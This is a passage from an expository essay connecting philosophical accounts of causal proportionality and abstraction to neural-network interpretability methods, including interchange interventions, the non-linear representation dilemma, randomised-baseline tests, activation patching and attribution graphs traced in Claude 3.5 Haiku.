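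Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that "red" and "red or tickled" widen an explanation in different ways. "Red" covers alternatives such as scarlet and crimson, since one chip cannot be both, whereas "red or tickled" joins distinct conditions that can occur together or separately. Moving from "scarlet" to "red" loses nothing, because "the chip was red" still implies that a cyan chip would have prevented the peck. But if the explanation is "red or tickled", it no longer follows that changing only the chip's colour would have prevented the peck, because the pigeon might have pecked in response to a tickle.

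His second example is a window that breaks when a rock hits it at 3.8 metres per second, though any speed above 3 would have broken it. "The rock was travelling faster than 3 metres per second" is a better explanation than one that gives the exact speed. Adding "or a bomb went off nearby" makes the explanation worse, because it suggests that stopping a bomb might have saved the window. Blanchard's rule is therefore to merge alternatives that have the same effect but keep distinct causes apart. Interventionists already need distinctness to say which variables can cause which, so they can adopt the rule without committing to natural properties.

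Blanchard limits his argument to single events. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, he thinks a list of all the causes is a good answer. Woodward's reply to Franklin-Hall explains how to give such an answer without merging the causes into one. A diagram can have separate arrows to pecking from red chips, tickling and brain stimulation. Unlike a diagram with one combined cause, it can show that a blindfold would break only the link from red chips. Woodward admits that he has no general account of when to combine variables.

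These replies handle Franklin-Hall's examples well and apply easily to neural networks. The values of a single unit are alternatives, so an explanation can group 1, 2 and 3 together as "positive". Different units are distinct because an experimenter can set each one independently. If only unit 4 was positive, "unit 4 or unit 7 was positive" is therefore a poor explanation of a single output, because it does not identify which unit to change.

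An explanation can be too general even without a list joined by "or". *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses the death of Socrates, who drank hemlock. Another deadly poison would also have killed him, so proportionality seems to favour "he drank poison", but few people would consider "he drank hemlock" too specific. This may be partly because people who ask about his death usually want to know how he died as well as why he did not survive, and the choice of poison affects how someone dies.

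### Permission to leave details out

The requirement to avoid needless distinctions had a separate problem. Sober and another philosopher, Lawrence Shapiro, imagined two quantities, X and Y, where Y equals 6 if X is either 3 or 22. When X is 3, "X was 3" is a worse explanation of Y's value by the 2010 definition than "X was 3 or 22", and it is hard to see why.

In 2018 Woodward dropped the requirement. Under his revised definition, one explanation of a specified effect ranks above another if it more fully represents what the effect depends on. "Red or not red" and a complete list of shades with the pigeon's responses now rank equally, as do the sign of the hidden unit and the list of six values. Woodward accepts that proportionality therefore permits the use of the coarse variable but doesn't require it. As *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out, this means he gives up trying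 to show that coarse explanations are better. Putnam had called an explanation of the peg in terms of its particles terrible, but on Woodward's revised view it would be no worse than the one in terms of shape, if anyone could produce it.

That last condition matters because Woodward compares only explanations that people can actually set out. In the mid-1950s the physicist Richard Feynman said he did not understand why superconductivity occurred. He had helped create the theory of how electrons behave, and superconductivity presumably follows from it in principle. Woodward argues that Feynman still had no explanation. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later provided one by showing what superconductivity depends on.

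Woodward argues that people's limited abilities explain why they want a coarse explanation but not why one is available. He quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who observed that if large objects were sensitive to every microscopic detail, modelling a bulldozer would mean modelling its quarks, a possibility they called "model chaos". Physicists can leave out the quarks because most microscopic details make no difference to how a bulldozer moves, and that would be true whether or not anyone could calculate the motion of quarks.

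Neural networks are unusual because a researcher can set the units to any values and compute the output, which nobody can do for the quarks in a bulldozer. But each run shows the output for only one combination of values. A hundred units with six possible values each have 6¹⁰⁰ combinations, or more than 10⁷⁷, which is too many to list. To explain how the output depends on the units across all these combinations, a researcher needs a shorter description, and whether an accurate one exists depends on the network.

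### Is specificity doing the work?

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, turn these ideas into measurements using information theory. The entropy H(E) is the average uncertainty about the effect, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information I(E; X) is the amount by which learning the value of X, when an intervention sets it, reduces that uncertainty. They define

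specificity of the cause = I(E; X) / H(E)

proportionality = I(E; X) / H(E, X)

where H(E, X) is the uncertainty about the effect and the cause together. Specificity is 1 if the cause settles the effect completely. Proportionality is 1 only if, in addition, the effect settles the cause, so it falls when the cause variable draws needless distinctions.

In the example with a threshold of 0, "oak" and "maple" are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Knowing either the sign or the exact value removes all of this uncertainty, so both have a specificity of 1. The joint uncertainty about the answer and the sign is also 1 bit, because each determines the other, so the sign's proportionality is 1. The joint uncertainty about the answer and the exact value is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, so the exact value's proportionality is only 1/2.58, or about 0.39.

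Gebharter and Eronen argue that specificity is the right measure if a good explanation must answer questions about how the effect would have differed. The unit's exact value determines its sign, so the sign gives no information about the answer that the exact value lacks. A coarse variable can therefore be as specific as the finer variable that determines it, but never more specific. They also point out that Woodward's revised definition no longer includes a penalty for needless distinctions, and that what remains of it is equivalent to specificity.

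This seems right about Woodward's definition, and it supports his conclusion that coarse explanations can at best tie with complete detailed ones. But the result depends on measuring an explanation only by the information it gives about the effect. Gebharter and Eronen set aside other advantages, such as being easier to understand, calculate with or apply to new cases. When two explanations are equally specific, as the sign and the list of six values are, it is reasonable to choose between them on such grounds.

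### When one detail matters

Now suppose that the threshold is permanently 1.5. A value of 1 produces "maple", and the other five values have the same effects as before. If an experimenter sets the unit to a positive value by choosing 1, 2 or 3 at random, the probability of "oak" is 2/3. Setting it to 1 lowers the probability to 0, and setting it to 2 or 3 raises it to 1. The sign is now only partly autonomous, because the exact value matters among the positive values but not among the negative ones, which all produce "maple".

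| Variable | Specificity at threshold 0 | Proportionality at threshold 0 | Specificity at threshold 1.5 | Proportionality at threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Exact value | 1 | 0.39 | 1 | 0.36 |

The sign now removes only half of the uncertainty about the answer, and the exact value scores higher on both measures. This illustrates Gebharter and Eronen's claim that nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether the coarse or the fine variable is more proportional. An experimenter could easily miss the change, because the instruction "set the unit to a positive value" is now ambiguous. An experimenter who always chose 2 or 3 would conclude that the sign determines the answer.

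The simplest remedy is a better coarse variable, one that records only whether the value is above or below 1.5. The exact value then becomes conditionally irrelevant again, because this single cut separates the values that produce "oak" from the rest. If the unit had thousands of values and the exceptions were scattered without pattern, no short description would work, and the result would be model chaos on a small scale.

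Another remedy is to keep the coarse variable (the unit was positive) and add the detail that matters (its value was not 1). Woodward recommends such mixed explanations for human behaviour. Facts about the brain probably make a difference to many psychological phenomena even when the psychological variables are fixed. If so, an explanation that includes both neural and psychological facts will be better than a purely psychological one, although adding particle physics would probably not improve it.

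One can also tolerate rare exceptions. The definition in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?* (Robertson, 2021) allows for them by requiring only that the probabilities on the two sides of the formula be approximately equal. Robertson's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. A pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, and its present position is usually enough to predict a later one. The prediction fails if the glider runs into other cells that are on, and whether it does depends on the detailed state of the grid. Adding the condition that nothing is in the way makes the prediction exact, but the prediction then covers fewer cases.

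Robertson argues that a coarse explanation can be partly independent of the details. The details always determine the coarse state, and some may still matter once that state is fixed. Independence also applies to particular facts rather than whole subjects. Evolutionary biology explains, without using physics, why European robins migrate, but explaining how they navigate requires quantum mechanics. Similarly, small differences in a language model's activations might not affect which tree it names most often but might affect whether the probability of "oak" is 0.97 or 0.94.

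In a large network, details are probably at best approximately irrelevant. Gebharter and Eronen note that exact irrelevance fails even if one detailed version of a mental state leads to an effect with probability 0.70 and another with probability 0.69. They expect such differences to be very common in the brain, where many causes interact, and the same reasoning applies to networks in which thousands of activations contribute to each score. How close the probabilities must be depends on the purpose. Robertson compares this to Newtonian mechanics, which is accurate enough for the path of a football but not for satellite navigation.

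A rule that is accurate on average can also fail completely in a rare case. If the hidden unit had a value of 1 in only one of every thousand positive cases, "positive values produce 'oak'" would be right 99.9% of the time, but setting the unit to 1 would still change the answer every time. Good predictions on ordinary inputs are therefore weak evidence that a detail is irrelevant. A stronger test is to change the detail while keeping the coarse variable fixed. The theory of causal abstraction applies such tests to whole models of a network.

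## When a simpler causal model is true of a network

Suppose a small network takes in three digits, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. One hypothesis is that it adds a and b, then adds c to the result. This description leaves out every weight and activation. Nobody can check it from the outputs alone, because a network that added b and c first would give the same answers. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when such a description is true. In this theory, a simple causal model is true of a detailed system if interventions on the two have matching results.

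### Two models and a map between them

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory as a foundation for interpretability research. Its causal models consist of variables and a rule for computing each variable's value from the others. The low-level model is the network itself. Its variables are the inputs, activations and outputs, and its weights determine the rules. The high-level model is the proposed explanation. For the adding network, it has five variables: the inputs a, b and c, the partial sum S = a + b, and the output S + c.

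A map connects the two models. It assigns a separate group of low-level variables to each high-level variable and translates the group's values into values of that variable. S might correspond to four neurons in the second layer, for instance, with one pattern of activations standing for S = 9 and another for S = 10. The map ignores neurons that belong to no group. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the high-level model, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

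τ(network after i) = high-level model after ω(i)

The left side means intervening on the network, running it and translating the result, while the right side means translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the high-level model. Suppose c is 3 and an experimenter sets the four neurons to the pattern for S = 9. The high-level model gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the network outputs 13, the explanation is false under this map, though it could still be true under a map that places S in other neurons.

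Geiger and colleagues show that every map of this kind combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Yablo's "red", which they discuss, merges values such as scarlet and crimson. In the "oak" or "maple" example, the sign of the hidden unit merges the values 1, 2 and 3 into "positive". With a threshold of 0, these values all have the same effect, so the exact value is conditionally irrelevant. With a threshold of 1.5, 1 has a different effect from 2 and 3. No rule in the high-level model can then match every result, so the explanation in terms of the sign is false of that network.

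### Swapping activations between inputs

Nobody can check the equation for every possible pattern of activations. Most patterns never occur when the network runs normally, and it is unclear how to translate them. Researchers therefore usually test only patterns that the network produces. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on a source input and record the activations at one site. They then run it on a base input and replace the activations at that site with the recorded ones. Finally, they make the corresponding replacement in the high-level model and compare its output with the network's.

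Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with an adding network like the one above. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 9). If the site holds a + b, the replacement changes its content from 3 to 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If the site holds b + c, its content changes from 5 to 14, and the network should output 1 + 14 = 15.

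But an output of 12 does not establish that the site holds a + b, because replacing c alone would also give 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. The table shows the expected outputs for the same base input with three different sources.

| What the site holds | Source (4, 5, 9) | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| c | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| a + b + c | 18 | 15 | 9 |
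| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 | 6 |

No single source in the table distinguishes all five possibilities, but (4, 5, 9) and (4, 5, 6) together do. The 2021 paper uses (4, 5, 6), which gives 12 whether the site holds a + b or b + c. A convincing test therefore needs many pairs of inputs.

The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of tested cases in which the network's output matches the high-level model's. Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and so a million pairs of base and source inputs. If the outputs match for every pair at the site for a + b, and the corresponding tests succeed at a site for c, the explanation is an abstraction of the network. A false explanation can still score above zero. If the site holds b + c instead, the a + b model predicts the output correctly whenever a and c change by the same amount between base and source, which happens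 in 6.7% of pairs. In a task with two possible answers, a false explanation can easily be right about half the time.

The 2021 paper also applies the method to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contain difficult combinations of words such as "every", "some" and "not". The high-level model compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results step by step. A network based on the language model BERT answered 88% of the test questions correctly and partly matched this high-level model. An LSTM, an older type of network, answered 46% correctly and showed no such structure. Interchange interventions can therefore reveal differences between networks that the researchers did not design.

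Millière and Buckner point out that, with large networks, researchers in practice aim for approximate abstraction. How good an approximation is depends on which interventions they test and how they summarise the errors. If a rule about the hidden unit has one rare exception, it will score almost perfectly on an average over ordinary inputs but fail completely on a measure based on the largest error. Geiger and colleagues' 2023 definition allows either measure, on the grounds that only some uses of a network require a perfectly faithful explanation.

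### True descriptions at every grain

A table that lists all 1,000 inputs to the adding network with their sums is also a high-level model. Its map leaves out everything between input and output, so the only possible intervention is to change the input. The table therefore passes every test if it records the outputs correctly. Geiger and colleagues note that any input-output behaviour fits a causal model with two variables, one for the input and one for the output. At the other extreme, the complete network is trivially an abstraction of itself.

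Many true descriptions can lie between these extremes, because an abstraction of an abstraction is also an abstraction of the original system. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with bubble sort, which repeatedly goes through a list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, until no swaps are needed. A full causal model includes every comparison. Ignoring the comparisons leaves a model of the list after each pass, and merging the passes leaves a model that relates only the unsorted list to the sorted one. All three models are true. The last resembles Sober's equilibrium explanations, since it gives the end state without describing how the system reaches it.

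Validity therefore cannot determine the right level of granularity. It rules out coarse descriptions that merge differences that matter, but a valid description may still contain very little information. We can use the table for the adding network to predict what would happen if c were 9, but not what would happen if someone changed an activation in the second layer. The table is enough for someone who only wants to predict sums, but anyone who wants to know how the network adds, or to repair it when it adds wrongly, needs a model with internal variables.

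*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) treats this as a trade-off between faithfulness and strength. A model with no internal structure is trivially faithful, while each variable added to it could be wrong. The paper therefore combines several high-level models and switches between them according to the input. For example, a network that adds a, b and c might add a and b first on some inputs and b and c first on others. For inputs that no structured model explains well, the combined model uses one with no internal variables. Strength is the number of inputs that a structured model covers at a given level of faithfulness. In experiments with the small language model GPT-2 on arithmetic and logic, combined models gave stronger explanations at every level of faithfulness. It is useful to report both quantities because a model that explains nothing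 would look perfect if judged on faithfulness alone.

### Rival explanations that pass the same tests

A table of sums and a model that adds a and b first can both be true of one network. Two explanations at a similar level of detail are more troubling if they attribute different steps to the same network and both pass the tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained the networks to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Computing "a or b, but not both" gives the same answers as computing "a without b, or b without a".

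In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, the researchers first searched for circuits that still computed XOR when the rest of the network was removed, and found 85. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and kept the interpretations in which all the gates were consistent with one another. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network where each might be. They found 159 maps with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

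A single neuron can have several interpretations, depending on which activations are counted as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if it is between 1 and 2. Either interpretation can hold if the surrounding neurons have interpretations consistent with it.

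These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits that differ by one connection count separately, and one algorithm found in two places counts as two explanations, although a network could contain two copies of a mechanism. But double counting cannot explain why two different algorithms both achieved perfect scores.

It is hard to know how far the result extends to language models. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect maps from 8 to 3,700. Training networks on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model is vastly larger than these networks but also performs vastly more tasks, and these differences would have opposite effects on the number of explanations if both trends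 continued. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example of how such rivals arise. An input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing B by fixing it at 0 leaves the output correct, and so does removing A instead. Three circuits therefore reproduce the behaviour: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, since A and B are equally small and play identical roles.

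An interchange intervention does help here. If we run the network on a base input of 0 but give A the value it has when the input is 1, the network outputs 1. The explanation that mentions only B predicts 0, because it gives A no effect on the output. Swapping B's value in the same way refutes the explanation that mentions only A, so only the circuit containing both units remains. Removing parts of the network had shown which parts were enough to produce the behaviour, but not which parts could affect it.

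Adding tests this way can only reduce the number of perfect explanations. Here, however, the network's structure was known in advance, and it was obvious which swap to try. In a large network, a backup route may be active only on certain inputs, and researchers would have to find those inputs first.

### When the map does the work

So far, each high-level variable has corresponded to particular neurons. In practice, information about one variable is often spread over many neurons, each of which also carries information about other variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore let the map change the coordinates first. For example, the activations of two neurons define a point on a plane. Rotating the axes gives the same point two new coordinates, one of which may equal a + b even if neither neuron's activation does. A method called distributed alignment search learns the rotation by adjusting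 the axes until swapping values along them makes the network's outputs match the high-level model's as often as possible.

Rotations are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a restriction such as linearity, almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of almost any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite, and that the algorithm's steps can fit into the network in the right order. It also assumes that the activations in every layer still identify the input, and that for each layer, every possible output results from some setting of that layer's activations.

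The last two assumptions suggest why the result holds. If a layer's activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can calculate from them any value the algorithm would compute. When an experimenter changes that value, the map can translate the change into activations that make the later layers produce the algorithm's answer. The high-level model then passes the test, even though the map has done much of the computation attributed to the network.

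Sutter and colleagues also showed that training can find such maps. They used sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a coin. Bob gave it to", where the right continuation is "Ann". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person mentioned. With non-linear maps, this algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights. These models could not do the task, so the experiment goes further than the theorem, which covers only networks that can do it.

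Flexible maps do not always produce high scores. In another task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. An algorithm that copied the first object and then computed the answer in one step scored about 50% with every type of map, the same as guessing. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained. The power of the map can therefore account for a low score as well as a high one.

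### Ways to narrow the field

The obvious response to the theorem is to allow only simple maps. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once training was complete, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout, including before training began. This is some evidence that the linear maps detected something the model had learned. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may also have supplied part of the solution. Networks also appear to encode some variables non-linearly, and a linear map could miss a true explanation that involves them. Restricting the map therefore makes an assumption about the network that needs support from outside the test.

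Another safeguard is to test the map on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences contained names missing from the maps' training data. The maps had apparently learned about particular names rather than how the network handles names in general. This test takes little effort, and any serious explanation should pass it. It is less useful for the XOR networks, which have only four distinct inputs apart from random noise. To choose between rival explanations of those networks, researchers need different interventions or stricter rules about what counts as an explanation.

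*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation as a statistical hypothesis. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the huge number of comparisons. The paper collects similar results from interpretability. For example, methods that highlight the important parts of an image have produced plausible pictures even after researchers randomised a network's weights.

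The proposed test is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network. If k of B random copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Twenty random copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained network's score. The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property from activations. Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing at predicting whether film reviews were positive, but no layer differed significantly from 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random copies. Much of this information is present in the initial representations of individual words, and it remains after passing through random layers.

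These experiments test what researchers can read from a network, not what happens when they intervene on it, but comparing trained and random networks is also useful for causal abstraction. A non-linear map that scores 100% on a trained Pythia model is no evidence that training produced the algorithm, because it also scores 100% on a random Pythia model. Even if an algorithm fits a trained network far better than random ones, it may not be the only explanation, since a rival algorithm could do the same.

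*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers state what quantity they measured, which interventions they used and which explanations the evidence cannot tell apart. For the adding network, a careful claim might be that swapping activations at one site changed the output as the a + b model predicts in 98% of random pairs of digits, and that the tests did not rule out a second site with the same role. The more striking claim "we found where the network adds a and b" would leave out that possibility.

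In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as claiming more than the method had established. In a typical example, a paper showed that changing a circuit affects a behaviour, then called it "the circuit" for that behaviour. The study classified claims largely by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which authors may use loosely, so it is better evidence of how researchers write than of how often they are wrong.

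Méloux and colleagues also consider whether explanations need to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network might likewise accept any explanation that works. The comparison applies only to explanations that agree about every possible intervention. In the example with two copying units, the explanation that mentions only A and the one that mentions only B agree on every ordinary input. But an engineer who relied on either to switch the output off would disable one unit and find that the other kept the output on.

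## Tracing the causes of a single output

Activation patching and attribution graphs can both be used to study why a language model produced one particular word. Activation patching finds parts of the network that the output depended on, and attribution graphs estimate the steps that led from the prompt to the output. Both methods start from the output, which suits someone who may have no explanation to propose and no interest in other inputs. Causal abstraction, by contrast, tests a proposed explanation over many inputs.

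### Activation patching

Activation patching is an interchange intervention without a high-level model to compare the result with. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of "The manager", which a model should continue with "is" rather than "are". A researcher copies the activation of one component, such as an attention head, from a run on "The managers" into a run on "The manager" and measures how far the output shifts from "is" towards "are". Repeating this for each component shows which ones affected the verb.

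The second prompt determines which contrast patching explains, as in Lewis's question about why he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford. Patching from "The managers" can show why the model produced "is" rather than "are", but not why it produced a verb at all, because the components responsible for that do the same thing on both prompts. Researchers who want a broader contrast can replace an activation with its average over ordinary text. Either way, patching shows that a component mattered but not what it computed.

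### Building an attribution graph

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing the intermediate steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The researchers trace features rather than neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, although Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are interpretable as they are.

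The researchers first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feedforward layers. Its units, called features, each take input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises inaccurate imitation and having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Putting the features in place of the feedforward layers gives a replacement model.

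Next, the researchers run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from each earlier one. They hold these patterns fixed, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream. Signals then travel from one feature to the next by multiplication and addition alone, so a single number gives the direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t:

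A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. If the source has an activation of 4 and the connection has a strength of 0.5, the source adds 2 to the target's input. The target's total input is the sum of these contributions, just as the score of "oak" is a sum of contributions from heads and feedforward layers.

Because the imitation is imperfect, the researchers add error terms equal to the difference between the real and imitated outputs. The corrected replacement model then matches every activation and score of the original on this prompt. The error terms would guarantee this match for any features, so it is no evidence that the features are right. In the graph, error terms appear as nodes that affect other nodes but have no causes themselves, and nobody can interpret them.

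Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A pruning algorithm estimates each node's influence on the output along all paths and deletes the least influential nodes and connections. Researchers choose how much to delete, which sets the grain of the explanation. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compare a graph of 236 nodes with one of 27. The larger has a completeness of 0.87 and the smaller 0.58, where completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph.

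The researchers then group similar features by hand. In one example, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's initial D matters on this prompt, so the researchers merge the three. Merging them follows the principle of proportionality, because the differences between the features have no effect here, though they might on a prompt about digital technology.

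A finished graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in that model, usually by reversing the sign of their activations or pushing them further below zero, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". It could have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

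In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas group and the capitals group together activate features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the "Austin" features.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals instead, the model's answer was not a capital. Dallas therefore explains why the answer was Austin rather than Sacramento, and the word "capital" explains why it was Austin rather than something else about Texas.

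In a further experiment, the researchers suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This adds to the record of how the model reached "Austin" by showing what would have happened if an intermediate step had been different, which is the kind of information Kitcher's Mechanist lacked.

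The experiments have two weaknesses. Ameisen and colleagues point out that interventions are almost certain to confirm a direct connection between two features, because the graph and the intervention rely on the same fixed weights. A more meaningful test is whether effects continue through later features to the output, as they did here. Researchers also often had to push features well below zero to suppress them, or well above their usual activations to insert them, so the results are better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size.

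### How much the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues judge that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those examples, they say, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Ameisen and colleagues made more systematic measurements on an 18-layer research model. Without error terms, their best replacement model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. For graphs from this replacement model before pruning, they report a completeness of 0.80. The same graphs scored only 0.61 on a stricter measure, the share of influence on the output that leads back to the prompt rather than to an error term.

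They also switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' estimates. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs put all the effects in the right order. The replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew over later layers. The graphs are therefore least reliable about long chains of causes, which a causal history is supposed to supply.

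A standard graph also leaves a gap in the explanation because it shows only active features. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and they are on by default. When a question is about someone famous, such as Michael Jordan, other features switch them off. The model answers partly because these features are inactive, so the graph omits part of the cause. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, since the first run alone couldn't show which inactive features mattered.

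### What fixed attention leaves out

Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph correctly traces this output to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that induction heads attend to that token because it came after an earlier "Aunt".

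The omission is worse for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options. It does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step affects the answer mainly by directing attention to option B.

In July 2025 Anthropic published a method that explains attention patterns in terms of interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) instead trains transcoders to imitate both the attention computations and the feedforward layers of GPT-2, a small model.

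Other work has reduced the compute needed to build the graphs and extended them to new models. Anthropic released tools for models with open weights in May 2025, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that computing a graph takes seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion weights and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds graphs for image generators and tests them by switching off individual sources, with median rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.69. This suggests that the approach works outside language, but it doesn't suggest that the approach has become more accurate.

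Interpreting the graphs is still slow. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts derived the final circuits. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group features, but its tests cover only 15 graphs from one model, and its grouping ignores how the features affect one another. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of models' mechanisms, but now gives more weight to research that is useful for safety within 18 months and to describing models at other levels of abstraction.

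### Backup causes

Some difficulties would remain even if the replacement model were perfect. Mueller argues that methods based on intervention systematically miss causes when an output has several that would each have been enough alone, which philosophers call overdetermination. In the earlier example of two units that copy the input, a researcher who gave the network an input of 1 and switched off one unit at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

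Attribution graphs work better when several routes lead to the same output, because they record what each unit contributed rather than whether the output would have changed without it. This matters because Lindsey and colleagues found several routes to the output on almost every prompt. For example, when Haiku says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, one route depends on Jordan and another promotes sports in general.

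A graph does not include a backup that becomes active only when the main route fails. This omission is harmless when explaining how the model produced an output, because the backup did nothing. But the backup may be the most important part of explaining whether the model would have produced the same output if the main route had failed. It is like the other foxes in Garfinkel's example, which would have eaten the rabbit if the first fox had not.

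### Chains that do not carry an effect

The first item in a chain of arrows may have had no effect on the last. In a well-known example from Mueller, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker, who would also have survived if it had never moved.

The same thing can happen in a network when two routes cancel. Suppose Q = P + R and the output is Q − P. Changing P changes Q, and changing Q while P stays fixed changes the output. But the output always equals R, so changing P alone has no effect on it.

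Attribution graphs keep the signs of the connections, so a researcher could notice the cancellation. The influence score used for pruning ignores signs, however. If P is 1 and R is 2, then Q is 3, and the output receives 3 from Q and −1 from P. Ignoring signs, Q supplies three quarters of the output's input and P one quarter. P also supplies a third of Q's input, so its total influence is

1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2

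The score credits P with half of the influence on an output that it cannot change.

Mueller cites conditions under which dependence is transitive, so that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A. It is sufficient that every route from A to C passes through B and that A can give B any of its possible values. Single neurons and features rarely meet these conditions, because many routes go around them. The whole residual stream at one layer is closer to a bottleneck, but it is too large to interpret. A finer description therefore makes the individual steps easier to understand but the overall effect harder to infer from them.

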